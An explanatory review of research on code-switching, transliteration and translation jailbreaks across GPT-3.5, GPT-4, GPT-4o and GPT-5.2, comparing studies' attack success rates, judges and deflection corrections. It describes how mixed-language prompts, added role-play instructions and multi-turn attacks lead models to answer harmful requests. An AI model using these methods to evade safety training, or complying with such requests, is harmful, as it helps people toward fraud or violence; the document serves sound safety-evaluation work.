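# Has the success of code-switching jailbreaks declined across generations of language models?

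## Mixed-language prompts and how their success is measured

Large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn patterns from large amounts of text and use them to respond to users. Before releasing a model, the developer gives it safety training, which teaches it to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help with fraud or violence. A jailbreak is a way of wording such a request so that the model answers it anyway. In a code-switching jailbreak, the user mixes two or more languages in one message, or writes a language in a script it does not normally use, and the model may then answer a request it would refuse in English.

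Researchers described several language-based jailbreaks in 2023, when GPT-4 was OpenAI's newest model. Several generations of models have followed. It is hard to tell whether the jailbreaks have become less effective since then, because studies measure success rates differently.

### Code-switching and transliteration

Code-switching means using two or more languages in one message, as in "Can you send me la receta for that soup?", where "la receta" is Spanish for "the recipe". Gupta, Jayarao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Code-Mixing and Code-Switching for Text in the LLM Era* that, strictly, code-switching happens between sentences and code-mixing happens within one. Many writers use the two terms interchangeably.

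Transliteration means writing a language in a script other than its usual one. The Hindi question "आज मौसम कैसा है?" ("How is the weather today?") becomes "Aaj mausam kaisa hai?" in Latin letters. People often combine transliteration with code-switching, as in "Aaj ka weather kaisa hai?", which is Hindi in Latin letters with an English noun.

Millions of people mix languages on social media and in messaging apps, according to Gupta and colleagues, so a developer cannot block mixed text without shutting out ordinary users. Transliterated text has no fixed spelling. Models read text in short chunks called tokens, and variant spellings of a word can break into quite different tokens, which makes the word harder to recognise. *Minionese*, a benchmark spanning 18 languages, treats translation, code-switching and transliteration as separate prompt types and finds a different pattern of weakness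 for each.

### Why English safety training may not carry over

Models learn most of their languages in pre-training, the long first stage in which they process text from across the web. Safety training comes later and uses far less data, most of it English. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, trace the weakness to this order, in which the model learns to answer in Thai or Bengali before it learns what to refuse in those languages. The problem is usually called mismatched generalisation, a term from a 2023 paper by Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt for cases where a model's abilities extend to a domain that its safety training does not cover.

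The imbalance extends beyond training data. *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI*, a position paper, observes that safety work in languages other than English tends to come late and to rely on translated datasets, smaller pools of human raters and less testing by people who try to break the model. In *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) reviewed nearly 300 publications from 2020 to 2024 and found that the gap between research on English and research on other languages was growing.

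English safety training carries over to other languages to some extent. *All Languages Matter* (2023) tested four widely used models and found some transfer, but too little to make safety work in those languages unnecessary. *The Language Barrier* (2024) found that safety training in languages with plenty of text made a model less harmful, while the same training data translated into low-resource languages (those with little text for a model to learn from) brought little or no improvement. Deng and colleagues report a more hopeful result for SeaLLM-v2, a model tuned for Southeast Asian languages. It gave unsafe answers to 2.9% of harmful prompts in Vietnamese and 4.4% in Thai, but 26% in Bengali and 30% in Swahili, which its makers had not targeted. Safety coverage seems to follow the languages in the training set fairly closely.

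Mixed-language prompts can succeed even though part of the prompt may be in English, where safety training is strongest. One possible explanation is that mixing languages weakens the influence of words that would normally trigger caution. *Attributional Safety Failures in Large Language Models under Code-Mixed Perturbations* (2025) gives an example in which a model from the French company Mistral answers a loaded question about immigrants and historical sites. Attribution scores estimate, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much each word contributed to an answer. In the English version, "destruction" scored 0.92 and "immigrants" 0.87, and the model replied neutrally. In the Hindi-English version, the score for "immigrants" dropped by 0.46, and the model made a hostile claim about immigrants. A single example cannot show how often this happens, but it suggests what might happen inside a model when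 safety training fails to carry over to a mixed prompt.

### The translation studies of 2023 and a follow-up

The best-known early figures are for prompts translated entirely into another language, which are closely related to mixed-language prompts. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) used Google Translate to translate 520 harmful instructions from AdvBench, a standard English test set, into twelve languages. They sent the translations to the June 2023 version of GPT-4, translated the answers back into English and labelled them by hand. They counted an answer as a success if it stayed on topic and either encouraged the harm or gave the user at least one step towards it.

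The attack success rate, the share of harmful prompts that receive a harmful answer, was 0.96% in English and 53.08% in Zulu. The widely cited 79% is higher than the rate for any one language because a prompt counts as a success if it works in at least one of Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani. Calculated the same way, the rate was 21.92% for four languages with a moderate amount of text and 10.96% for four with a large amount.

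At almost the same time, Deng and colleagues built MultiJail, a test set of 315 harmful prompts, with 15 from OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and 300 from a collection by Anthropic, the developer of Claude. Native speakers translated the prompts into nine languages, from Chinese and Italian to Swahili and Javanese. The team tested the June 2023 versions of ChatGPT (the GPT-3.5 model) and GPT-4, and used GPT-4 as the judge model to sort the answers into safe, unsafe and invalid. Its labels had closely matched those of human raters on a small pilot set.

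Translation alone had a modest effect. Across the nine languages, ChatGPT gave unsafe answers to 10.19% of the prompts and GPT-4 to 5.96%, compared with less than 1% in English for both. The much higher figures in the paper's abstract, 80.92% and 40.71%, come from a second test, which put a well-known role-play jailbreak in English before each translated prompt. Most of the increase came from this added instruction, with which ChatGPT gave unsafe answers to 72.06% of the prompts even when they were in English. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) repeated both tests on three other models with a different set of harmful prompts. Translation alone again produced fairly low scores, and the added instruction made the attack far more effective.

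In a later study, *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages*, Marx and Dunaiski (2026) tested translated prompts on seven more recent commercial models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They used Google Translate to translate MultiJail prompts into Afrikaans, Kiswahili (Swahili), isiXhosa and isiZulu, and kept only the 47 that translated best. Only DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful answers more than 10% of the time, at 17.4% in isiZulu and 13.0% in Kiswahili. With 47 prompts, a single answer changes a rate by about two percentage points.

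Those models were far from safe in general. When Marx and Dunaiski spread the harmful aim over several turns, success rates in Kiswahili ranged from 41.8% to 70.9%, depending on the model. Rates in isiXhosa and isiZulu were lower, but the models also produced more irrelevant text and gibberish in those two languages. Native speakers who corrected the wording and adapted the conversation as it went got more harmful answers from a subset of the models. The low automated rates were therefore partly due to garbled prompts.

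### Success, refusal and deflection

A model that does not understand a harmful request will rarely give a useful answer to it, and a researcher who counts only harmful answers will record that failure as safe behaviour. Researchers therefore need to distinguish harmful answers, refusals and deflections. A deflection is neither harmful nor a refusal, usually because the model did not understand the prompt. The attack success rate, the refusal rate and the deflection rate are the shares of answers in each category. In a scheme such as that of *TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026), each answer gets exactly one label, so the three rates add up to 100%.

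Many studies classify answers differently. Yong and colleagues have a category for unclear answers but count "I don't understand this language" as a refusal. Some researchers allow an answer to be both a refusal and a success. Others count every answer that is not a refusal as a success, which makes a confused model look dangerous.

Two further measures help in comparing models. The code-switching ratio indicates how much the mixture adds to the risk that already exists in English:

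code-switching ratio = attack success rate on mixed-language prompts ÷ attack success rate on the same prompts in English

A ratio of 1 means that mixing languages makes no difference, and a ratio of 3 means that it triples the success rate. The ratio is unstable when the English rate is close to zero. The same calculation on Deng and colleagues' results for translated prompts gives a ratio of about 16 for ChatGPT and about 6 for GPT-4. That large apparent improvement is uncertain because ChatGPT's English rate of 0.63% represents only two harmful answers out of 315. A third harmful answer would have lowered its ratio to about 11. The ratio can also rise while a model becomes safer. If the English rate falls from 10% to 1% and the mixed rate from 20% to 5%, the ratio rises from 2 to 5.

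The other measure leaves deflections out of account:

success rate among engaged answers = attack success rate ÷ (1 − deflection rate)

Suppose that an older and a newer model each receive the same 100 mixed-language prompts. The older model gives 20 harmful answers, refuses 20 times and deflects 60 times. The newer one gives 20 harmful answers, refuses 75 times and deflects 5 times. The attack success rate is 20% for both. Excluding deflections, however, the rate is 50% for the older model (20 of 40) and 21% for the newer one (20 of 95), because the newer model understands far more of the prompts and refuses most of those it understands.

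The correction can also change the order of real results. The table shows Yong and colleagues' GPT-4 figures after the correction, with unclear answers treated as deflections.

| Language of the prompt | Harmful answers (%) | Refusals (%) | Unclear answers (%) | Success among engaged answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.96 | 99.04 | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| Zulu | 53.08 | 17.12 | 29.80 | 75.6 |
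| Scots Gaelic | 43.08 | 45.19 | 11.73 | 48.8 |
| Hmong | 28.85 | 4.62 | 66.53 | 86.2 |
| Guarani | 15.96 | 18.27 | 65.77 | 46.6 |

Hmong prompts drew harmful answers from GPT-4 little more than half as often as Zulu prompts did. GPT-4 hardly ever refused the Hmong prompts but mostly failed to understand them, so a model with better Hmong and no better safety training would have given many more harmful answers.

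Both success rates are needed. The raw rate measures how often an attacker succeeds against a model today. The rate among engaged answers comes closer to measuring the safety training, but it is imperfect. The prompts that a weak model understands may be the simplest and most blatant ones, which would not be a fair sample of the whole set.

### What a fair comparison of generations needs

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that two attack success rates can be compared only if both accurately estimate the same quantity. They give the medical example of a new drug, whose survival rate after two years can't be fairly compared with an old drug's after three. Comparing generations of models therefore requires the same prompts, judge and settings, and models of a similar tier.

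The prompts must be the same in substance as well as in number. In *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation*, Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2026) point out that a translation model with safety training may refuse to translate a harmful request or may soften it. In their own translated collection, 1.2% of the audited items were still in English although they had passed the format checks. The prompts must also be harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the ten prompts on political activities in one published test set and judged that complying would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only one of them. Answering the other nine does not make a model unsafe, and a newer model has no reason to refuse them. AdvBench and MultiJail have been public since 2023, so a recent model may refuse their prompts only because they were in its training data.

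The number of attempts affects the measured success rate as much as the wording does. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a paper that reported 89% success for one attack and 31% for another on the same model. The first attack had 392 tries at each prompt and counted as a success if any of them worked, while the second had a single try. If a prompt has a 1% chance of working each time, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. The 79% in the 2023 translation study reflects the same effect to a lesser degree, with four tries per prompt.

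Using one judge for all models is necessary but not sufficient, because a judge can make different mistakes on different models. The rate that a study observes depends on the true rate and on two properties of the judge:

observed rate = (share of harmful answers the judge catches × true rate) + (share of harmless answers it wrongly flags × (1 − true rate))

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true success rate of 50% and the judge is right about 80% of the time on each, yet the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if the judge flags 76% of harmful answers and 16% of harmless ones for the first system, but 90% and 30% for the second. Generations of a model differ in the length and style of their answers, so the judge's error rates could differ between them too. The remedy is to check the judge against human labels separately for each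 model.

Deng and colleagues measured how much some test settings affect the success rate. Selecting ChatGPT's words with some randomness, instead of always taking the likeliest, raised its average rate by 1.25 percentage points. Using machine translation instead of human translation added about one point. Translating the role-play instruction into the language of the prompt, instead of leaving it in English, cut the success rate from 80.92% to 58.66%.

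Of the conditions for a fair comparison, studies most often neglect model tier. Developers sell large and small models side by side, and a new generation's small model may be a poor match for the previous generation's flagship. MultiJail's comparison of ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and GPT-4 is otherwise a good test, since it used the same prompts and settings for both, and the average rate fell from 10.19% to 5.96%. But GPT-4 was the more expensive flagship and GPT-3.5 the cheaper everyday model, so the drop reflects a change of tier as well as generation. MultiJail also used GPT-4 to judge GPT-4's own answers. The rate fell from 18.10% to 5.08% in Thai and from 28.25% to 12.7% in Bengali, but rose from 8.57% to 11.43% in Javanese.

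### Why the published figures do not form one trend line

The 79% rate from 2023 and the single-digit rates for most models in the 2026 study don't show that the problem has nearly gone away, because the studies' designs don't allow that comparison.

| | Yong and colleagues | Deng and colleagues | Marx and Dunaiski |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 520 from AdvBench | 315 (MultiJail) | 47 from MultiJail |
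| Translation | Google Translate | Native speakers | Google Translate, best results only |
| Languages besides English | Twelve | Nine | Four |
| Who labelled the answers | People | GPT-4 | People |
| Models | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | Seven later models |

The two studies from 2023 tested the same version of GPT-4. For an attacker who may pick any of the low-resource languages, Yong and colleagues report a success rate of 79.04% and Deng and colleagues report 22.86%. Much of this 56-point gap probably comes from the choice of languages. Bengali is the only low-resource language in Deng and colleagues' MultiJail study that Yong and colleagues also tested, and the two results nearly match, at 12.7% and 13.27%. Comparing the papers by category would hide this agreement, because Deng and colleagues class Bengali as low-resource, by its share of web text, while Yong and colleagues class it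 as mid-resource, by a broader scheme.

Plain translation into Kiswahili was already a weak attack in 2023. In the MultiJail study, without a role-play instruction, GPT-3.5 gave unsafe answers to 7.94% of the Kiswahili prompts and GPT-4 to 6.35%. Marx and Dunaiski compare their low Kiswahili rates with the study's figure of 83.49% for GPT-3.5, and conclude that changes to the models' safeguards have made plain translation less effective. But that figure comes from the test with the role-play instruction, which their single-turn prompts did not contain, so the fall from 83% did not happen. DeepSeek-V3, with 13.0%, did worse than either GPT model did without the instruction.

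## GPT-3.5 against GPT-4o in two tests from 2024

In mid-2024, two research teams each gave the same mixed-language prompts to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, OpenAI's flagship model, released that May. Both tests measured code-switching itself rather than full translation. *Code-Switching Red-Teaming* (Yoo, Yang and Lee, 2024) found that the attack success rate hardly fell from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, while *Multilingual Blending* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found that it fell by more than half.

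The choice of models cannot explain the difference, because both teams used the January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 and the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and set them to always choose the most likely next token. The tests date from 2024, although Song and colleagues published their paper in conference proceedings in April 2025 and Yoo and colleagues published theirs in July 2025. Both models are now several generations old.

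### A small decline on prompts in up to ten languages

Yoo and colleagues had GPT-4o merge the English original and nine human translations of each of the 315 MultiJail prompts into a single prompt. The merged prompts contained about eight languages on average, with English making up a fifth of the tokens. They tested ten models and used GPT-4o to label separately whether each answer was harmful, whether it contained a refusal, and whether it responded to what the user meant, which the paper calls comprehension. An answer that opens with a refusal and then gives harmful detail therefore counts as both a refusal and a successful jailbreak.

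The table gives the results for six of the models. The figures in brackets are sizes in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

| Model | Harmful answers, English (%) | Harmful answers, mixed (%) | Code-switching ratio | Refusals, mixed (%) | Comprehension, mixed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 15.43 | 29.52 | 1.91 | 52.73 | 65.40 |
| GPT-4o | 13.65 | 26.03 | 1.91 | 54.18 | 67.22 |
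| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1.27 | 3.18 | 2.50 | 67.03 | 80.25 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 16.28 | 33.63 | 2.07 | 45.08 | 78.11 |
| Qwen 1.5 (7B) | 20.45 | 46.74 | 2.29 | 52.11 | 85.14 |
| Mistral (7B) | 18.13 | 43.17 | 2.38 | 53.85 | 70.18 |

The code-switching ratios for the two GPT models are almost identical:

GPT-3.5: 29.52 ÷ 15.43 = 1.91

GPT-4o: 26.03 ÷ 13.65 = 1.91

Mixing languages nearly doubled the success rate on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The rate was about 12% lower on GPT-4o than on GPT-3.5 for both mixed-language and English prompts. GPT-4o was slightly safer overall, but these figures are no evidence that OpenAI had made progress in defending against code-switching in particular.

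Even the overall fall, from 93 harmful answers out of 315 to 82, is uncertain. If the two sets of answers are treated as independent samples, the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a rise of 3.5 percentage points to a fall of 10.5.

In the same paper, however, GPT-4o gave harmful answers more often than GPT-3.5 to prompts entirely in Chinese (18.10% against 13.49%), Korean (19.37% against 16.57%) and Javanese (21.02% against 19.01%). The two models had almost the same rate on the Sandwich Attack, an earlier method by Upadhayay and Behzadan that surrounds a harmful question with harmless ones in other languages. Yoo and colleagues also made a second set of mixed prompts from machine translations. On this set GPT-3.5 gave harmful answers 22.70% of the time and GPT-4o 23.46%, a small rise where the first set had shown a small decline. They suggest that the human translators had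 used slang that expressed the harmful aim indirectly, while the machine's wording was more direct and easier for a model to recognise. If so, the more direct wording helped GPT-3.5 much more than it helped GPT-4o.

The English figures are odd. GPT-4o's answers to the English prompts contained a refusal 99.18% of the time, yet the judge labelled 13.65% of them harmful. The two figures add up to 112.83%, so at least 12.83% of the answers carried both labels. More than nine in ten of the English attacks counted as successful against GPT-4o therefore produced an answer containing a refusal, and the same is true of GPT-3.5. Some of those answers may have gone on to say something harmful. But Deng and colleagues had put the same English prompts to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a year earlier and found unsafe answers less than 1% of the time, which makes it more likely that the judge was labelling harmless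 refusals as harmful.

Yoo and colleagues checked the judge only on answers to mixed prompts. One of them labelled 120 of these answers by hand, twelve from each model. The paper reports a correlation of 90.4 between GPT-4o's harm labels and the human ones, and 61.0 for Meta's Llama Guard classifier, but doesn't name the statistic. Twelve answers per model are too few to show whether the judge treated GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o alike.

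If the judge inflated the English rates, a ratio of 1.91 is too low. At most 1.16% of GPT-3.5's answers to English prompts and 0.82% of GPT-4o's could have been harmful without any refusal. The paper does not give the matching figures for mixed prompts, so a stricter ratio cannot be calculated, but it could be several times higher for both models. Mixing languages had a real effect in at least one category, hate speech. GPT-3.5 gave no harmful answers to the English prompts in that category, so false alarms cannot have inflated the baseline, and it gave harmful answers to 7.63% of the mixed prompts.

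Both GPT models misunderstood about a third of the mixed-language prompts. Excluding those answers raises the attack success rate to 45.1% for GPT-3.5 (29.52 ÷ 0.6540) and 38.7% for GPT-4o (26.03 ÷ 0.6722), assuming that every harmful answer was also counted as understood. The drop between the two models then grows from 3.5 to 6.4 percentage points. GPT-4o had the lower success rate even though it was far better at understanding mixed-language text in general, with 70.90% accuracy on harmless questions compared with 51.76% for GPT-3.5.

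Qwen 1.5 had both the highest comprehension score and the highest success rate. Among engaged answers, however, the attack succeeded more often on Mistral (61.5%) than on Qwen (54.9%). Claude 3 Sonnet gave harmful answers to only 3.18% of the mixed prompts, although its training may have included the English originals. It gave them more often to prompts entirely in Korean (13.40%) or Javanese (8.89%). Its high ratio of 2.50 comes from only about ten harmful answers against four. The other Claude 3 models, Haiku and Opus, had rates of 9.04% and 3.21% on the mixed prompts.

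Across these six models, the average success rate rose from 14.2% on English prompts to 30.4% on mixed prompts, an increase of about 114%. The paper's abstract gives the increase as 46.7%, which is also Qwen 1.5's success rate on mixed prompts, so the abstract's figure may be a mistake.

Yoo and colleagues also compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3, Qwen 1.5 and Mistral families. The larger models gave fewer harmful answers, refused more often and understood more of the prompts. They call this a scaling law, which is a strong term for a comparison of two or three sizes per family, and the larger Mistral model, Mixtral, also has a different architecture. The result still matters for the GPT comparison, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o differ in tier as well as generation, and the difference in tier alone could produce a fall as small as the one observed.

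In a further experiment, the team generated a version of each prompt for every combination of two, four, six, eight or ten of the ten languages, and tested GPT-4o and Llama 3 (8B) on the resulting 160,965 prompts. Attacks succeeded more often when prompts mixed more languages and when a larger share of those languages were low-resource.

### A large decline when the answer must be mixed too

Song and colleagues used fewer prompts and chose them more carefully. They took 120 from MultiJail, AdvBench and a collection of jailbreaks found online, with 20 in each of six categories such as hate speech and malware. They left out prompts without a clear harmful aim, such as a MultiJail question about which bike locks best prevent theft. Each test prompt mixed two to six languages, and an automatic check discarded versions whose meaning differed too much from the original.

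Unlike Yoo and colleagues, they also told the model to answer in the same mixture of languages. They then translated the answer into English and scored it with Perspective API, a tool that estimates how readers would perceive an online comment. A toxicity score of 0.5, for instance, means that about half of readers would find the text toxic. They counted an answer as unsafe if it scored above 0.3 on any of ten attributes, including toxicity, insult, threat and profanity.

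The abstract gives success rates of 67.23% for GPT-3.5 and 40.34% for GPT-4o, which are the highest for each model and come from different mixtures. The mixture that produced 67.23% on GPT-3.5 produced 31.93% on GPT-4o, and the one that produced 40.34% on GPT-4o produced 57.14% on GPT-3.5. Averages calculated from the paper's tables give a more complete comparison.

| Prompts | GPT-3.5 (%) | GPT-4o (%) | Relative fall (%) |
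|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.67 | 0.00 | 100 |
| Average of 12 single languages, English included | 8.9 | 3.2 | 64 |
| Average of 50 mixed-language results | 50.6 | 21.4 | 58 |
| Highest mixed-language result | 67.23 | 40.34 | 40 |

GPT-4o had the lower rate in all 50 comparisons, by between 17 and 38 percentage points. Two of the mixtures appear twice in the tables, and their rates differ by about two to four points between runs. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the gap between the models.

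GPT-3.5's code-switching ratio is about 30, but it depends on only two harmful English answers out of 120. GPT-4o's can't be calculated because the model gave no harmful English answers. Dividing by the average for single languages is more stable, and gives 5.7 for GPT-3.5 and 6.7 for GPT-4o. Mixing languages therefore multiplied the risk at least as much on the newer model as on the older one. In both studies, success on mixed prompts fell roughly in proportion to success on unmixed ones, although the headline figures differ.

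The size of the decline depended on which languages the prompt combined. When they all belonged to one branch of the Indo-European family, such as the Germanic languages, the average rate fell by 74%, from 43.4% to 11.5%. When they came from different branches, it fell by 45%, from 53.8% to 29.7%. The rate fell by a similar 41% for mixtures of languages that build words in different ways. GPT-4o seems to have improved most on mixtures of closely related languages, though the pattern has exceptions. For example, the rate fell by 61% for a series built around Vietnamese and Thai, which are unrelated.

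In all three series that Song and colleagues tested, the success rate peaked with three to five languages on both models, whereas Yoo and colleagues had found that success rose steadily as languages were added. With more than five, GPT-3.5 sometimes translated the question into English instead of answering it. Mixtures of many languages may have been harder to handle in this study because the models had to write an answer in every language of the prompt.

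To look for a cause, the team measured how uncertain the models were about the first token of the answer. They used Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ p(x) log p(x)

Here p(x) is the probability the model assigns to token x, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. The result is zero when one token has all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads over more tokens. For safe answers to English prompts, it was 0.11 on GPT-3.5 and 0.37 on GPT-4o. For mixed prompts, it averaged 1.22 and 1.31 for safe answers, and 1.52 and 1.60 for unsafe ones. GPT-4o was therefore just as uncertain as GPT-3.5 about how to begin answering mixed prompts, even though it gave far fewer unsafe answers. Song and colleagues interpret the high values as a sign of confusion that could lead to unsafe output. They also point out a simpler cause, that a model told to answer in several languages has more possible first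 words to choose from.

The same attack worked on open models, which anyone can download. Averaged over three mixtures, the success rate was 37.6% on Mixtral 8x7B, 29.7% on Qwen 1.5 (72B), 23.0% on Llama 3 (70B) and 20.8% on Mixtral 8x22B. None of them exceeded 6% in English. Llama 3 (8B) had the lowest rate, 12.9%, but according to Song and colleagues, it could answer only in English and failed to follow the instruction to mix languages. Its low rate is therefore not evidence of better safety training, or against Yoo and colleagues' finding that larger models are safer.

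### Why the two estimates differ

In their abstracts and headline tables, Song and colleagues report the highest of 50 results, while the other study reports an average over 315 prompts. This difference makes code-switching look much more dangerous in the study by Song and colleagues, but it does not explain the larger decline they found. Using their averages instead of their peaks increases the relative fall from 40% to 58%.

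The required answer format had a large effect, which the team measured by mixing languages in the prompt, in the answer or in both. These are the averages over three mixtures:

| Language of the prompt | Required language of the answer | GPT-3.5 (%) | GPT-4o (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Mixed | 22.8 | 0.0 |
| Mixed | English | 36.3 | 13.2 |
| Mixed | Mixed | 53.8 | 29.7 |

GPT-3.5 gave unsafe answers more than a fifth of the time when a request was written entirely in English but asked for a mixed-language answer. GPT-4o never did, so this weakness seems to have disappeared between the two models.

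In the test by Yoo and colleagues, models mostly answered in English without being told to, so the middle row is the closest match to their conditions. In that row the rate falls from 36.3% to 13.2%, compared with a fall from 29.5% to 26.0% in their test. The answer format therefore explains why the rates in *Multilingual Blending* are so high, but not why the declines differ. The two studies roughly agree about GPT-3.5, but GPT-4o was about twice as vulnerable in the test by Yoo and colleagues.

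The judges may account for part of this. Perspective API rates how offensive a text sounds, and calm, accurate instructions for fraud may not sound offensive. *From LLMs to MLLMs to Agents* (2025), a survey of jailbreak research, describes scores above 0.7 as clearly harmful and scores between 0.3 and 0.7 as probably harmful, so a threshold of 0.3 is fairly sensitive. The survey also notes that the tool tends to give longer texts lower scores. If GPT-4o wrote longer or more measured answers than GPT-3.5, some of its apparent improvement would come from how the tool scores text. Song and colleagues do not report the length of the answers or a comparison of the tool's labels with human ones.

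GPT-4o, as the judge for Yoo and colleagues, seems to have had the opposite fault of flagging too much. False alarms raise the rates of both models and can hide a difference between them. A rough calculation shows how much they could hide here. Suppose that the judge caught every harmful answer, and that all the harmful labels in English were mistakes which it repeated at the same rate on mixed prompts. The true rates on mixed prompts would then be:

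GPT-3.5: (29.52 − 15.43) ÷ (100 − 15.43) = 16.7%

GPT-4o: (26.03 − 13.65) ÷ (100 − 13.65) = 14.3%

That is still a fall of only 14%, compared with 64% in the closest matching condition of the other study, so over-flagging of this kind cannot explain most of the disagreement.

A judge can also miss harmful answers. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared the labels of GPT-4o-mini, a smaller relative of GPT-4o, with those of two human annotators on 200 answers. The model disagreed with the humans on 14, and 13 of those were answers that it passed and the humans considered unsafe. Such errors narrow the measured gap between two models, because they remove more answers from the count of the more harmful one. If GPT-4o made similar errors as the judge in Yoo and colleagues' test, the true gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o would be larger than the measured 3.5 points. The relative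 fall would be the same if the judge missed an equal share of each model's harmful answers.

*Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) checked its labels more thoroughly. It tested GPT-4o and four other models, with a Claude model as the judge. A human annotator who could not see the judge's labels marked 185 answers, including 55 to code-switched prompts. On whether an answer was unsafe, the annotator and the judge had a Cohen's kappa of 0.86, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. A second judge, GPT-4o, gave the same label as the first on 95.2% of a separate sample, but the kappa was only 0.67. Most answers in such tests are safe, so two judges will often agree by chance, and a high percentage of matching labels can hide much disagreement about the unsafe ones.

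The choice of prompts probably matters as well. Song and colleagues kept only requests with an unmistakable harmful aim, which a more capable model may recognise more easily. The full MultiJail set includes questions that both generations can reasonably answer, and these make any improvement look smaller. The languages also differed. Yoo and colleagues' ten languages come mostly from unrelated families and include Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, while many of the mixtures in *Multilingual Blending* consist of European languages. GPT-4o improved less on the more varied of these European mixtures, which fits the small decline that Yoo and colleagues found. But even on those mixtures jailbreak success fell by more than 40%, so the choice of languages is at best part of the explanation. Neither team scored one set of answers with both judges, which would have shown how much of the disagreement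 comes from measurement.

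## GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2 on African-language prompts mixed with English

The tests from 2024 stop at GPT-4o. For TukaBench, Akinode and colleagues gave the same mixed-language prompts to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, and found attack success rates of 26.5%, 24.2% and 10.4%. The small drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o understates the improvement, because GPT-3.5 deflected almost half of the prompts, which kept its success rate low. Among answers that engaged with the prompt, the success rate fell by roughly half from each model to the next.

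### How the team wrote the prompts and labelled the answers

The mixed-language prompts began as 343 requests in English. Data collectors in Nigeria wrote them about local institutions, conflicts and forms of fraud that are missing from existing test sets. A third of the requests concern physical harm and a quarter concern fraud or deception. The collectors tested the requests on GPT-5.2 as they wrote, to weed out those it recognised too easily. The team did not show the collectors JailbreakBench, a widely used English set of 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, so that they would not imitate its style. The requests were new, so none of the three GPT models can have been trained on them.

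Two translators per language corrected machine translations of the requests and adapted local details for other parts of Africa. A language model specialised in African languages then generated versions that mixed each language with English, and human annotators corrected these until they read naturally. The mixed set covers Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Chichewa, Swahili and Yoruba. The team also translated the requests into isiXhosa, but ran out of time to check the mixed isiXhosa versions.

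Each prompt therefore mixes only two languages, as many bilingual Africans do every day. Yoo and colleagues' prompts mixed about eight, which nobody does in ordinary conversation. TukaBench is the more realistic test of how a model treats bilingual users, but probably a weaker attack.

The models received the prompts with no added jailbreak instruction and always generated the most likely next token. GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, was the judge. It labelled each answer as harmful, refused or deflected, based on the answer and the original English prompt.

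GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 were both OpenAI's main models when they came out, so differences in tier distort this comparison less than the one with GPT-3.5. Akinode and colleagues do not say which variant of GPT-5.2 they tested. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025) lists two, Instant and Thinking.

### The correction for deflection

The table gives averages over the six languages, with the corrected rate in the last column.

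| Model | Harmful answers (%) | Refusals (%) | Deflections (%) | Success among engaged answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 26.5 | 26.2 | 47.3 | 50.3 |
| GPT-4o | 24.2 | 62.8 | 13.0 | 27.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 10.4 | 82.6 | 7.0 | 11.2 |

The calculation for GPT-3.5 is:

26.5 ÷ (100 − 47.3) = 50.3%

When the models engaged with a harmful request, GPT-3.5 complied about half the time, GPT-4o a little more than a quarter of the time, and GPT-5.2 about a ninth. This corrected rate fell by 45% from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o. The raw rate, which also counts responses that deflected the request, fell by 9%, which could easily be chance. From GPT-4o to GPT-5.2, the raw rate fell by 57% and the corrected rate by 60%. These falls are similar because neither model deflected often.

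Results for single languages show the effect of the correction. On prompts that mixed Chichewa with English, GPT-4o refused far more often than GPT-3.5 (62.4% against 17.2%), but it also gave harmful answers more often (25.4% against 16.3%). This raw success rate rose because GPT-4o understood many more of the prompts and answered some of those. It deflected only 12.2% of them, compared with 66.5% for GPT-3.5.

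Swahili is a useful check on the method because GPT-3.5 deflected only 14.6% of the Swahili prompts, so the correction has little effect. The raw success rate fell from 40.8% on GPT-3.5 to 25.4% on GPT-4o and 9.6% on GPT-5.2. The corrected rates are 47.8%, 27.7% and 10.2%, close to the corrected averages for all six languages. The 50% estimate for GPT-3.5 therefore does not seem to be an artifact of which prompts the model deflected.

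Comprehension tests support this reading of GPT-3.5's deflections. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that accuracy on a set of school science questions in Hausa rose from 6.1% with GPT-3.5 to 71.4% with GPT-4o. The questions are multiple-choice, so 6.1% is worse than guessing and suggests that GPT-3.5 often gave no usable answer. *IrokoBench* (2024), an independent benchmark for African languages, shows a smaller gain. On one of its tests, scores rose from 38.0% with GPT-3.5 to 67.2% with GPT-4o in Hausa, and from 31.2% to 59.8% in Amharic. Of the five languages that both benchmarks cover, GPT-3.5 did best in Swahili, where it also deflected least.

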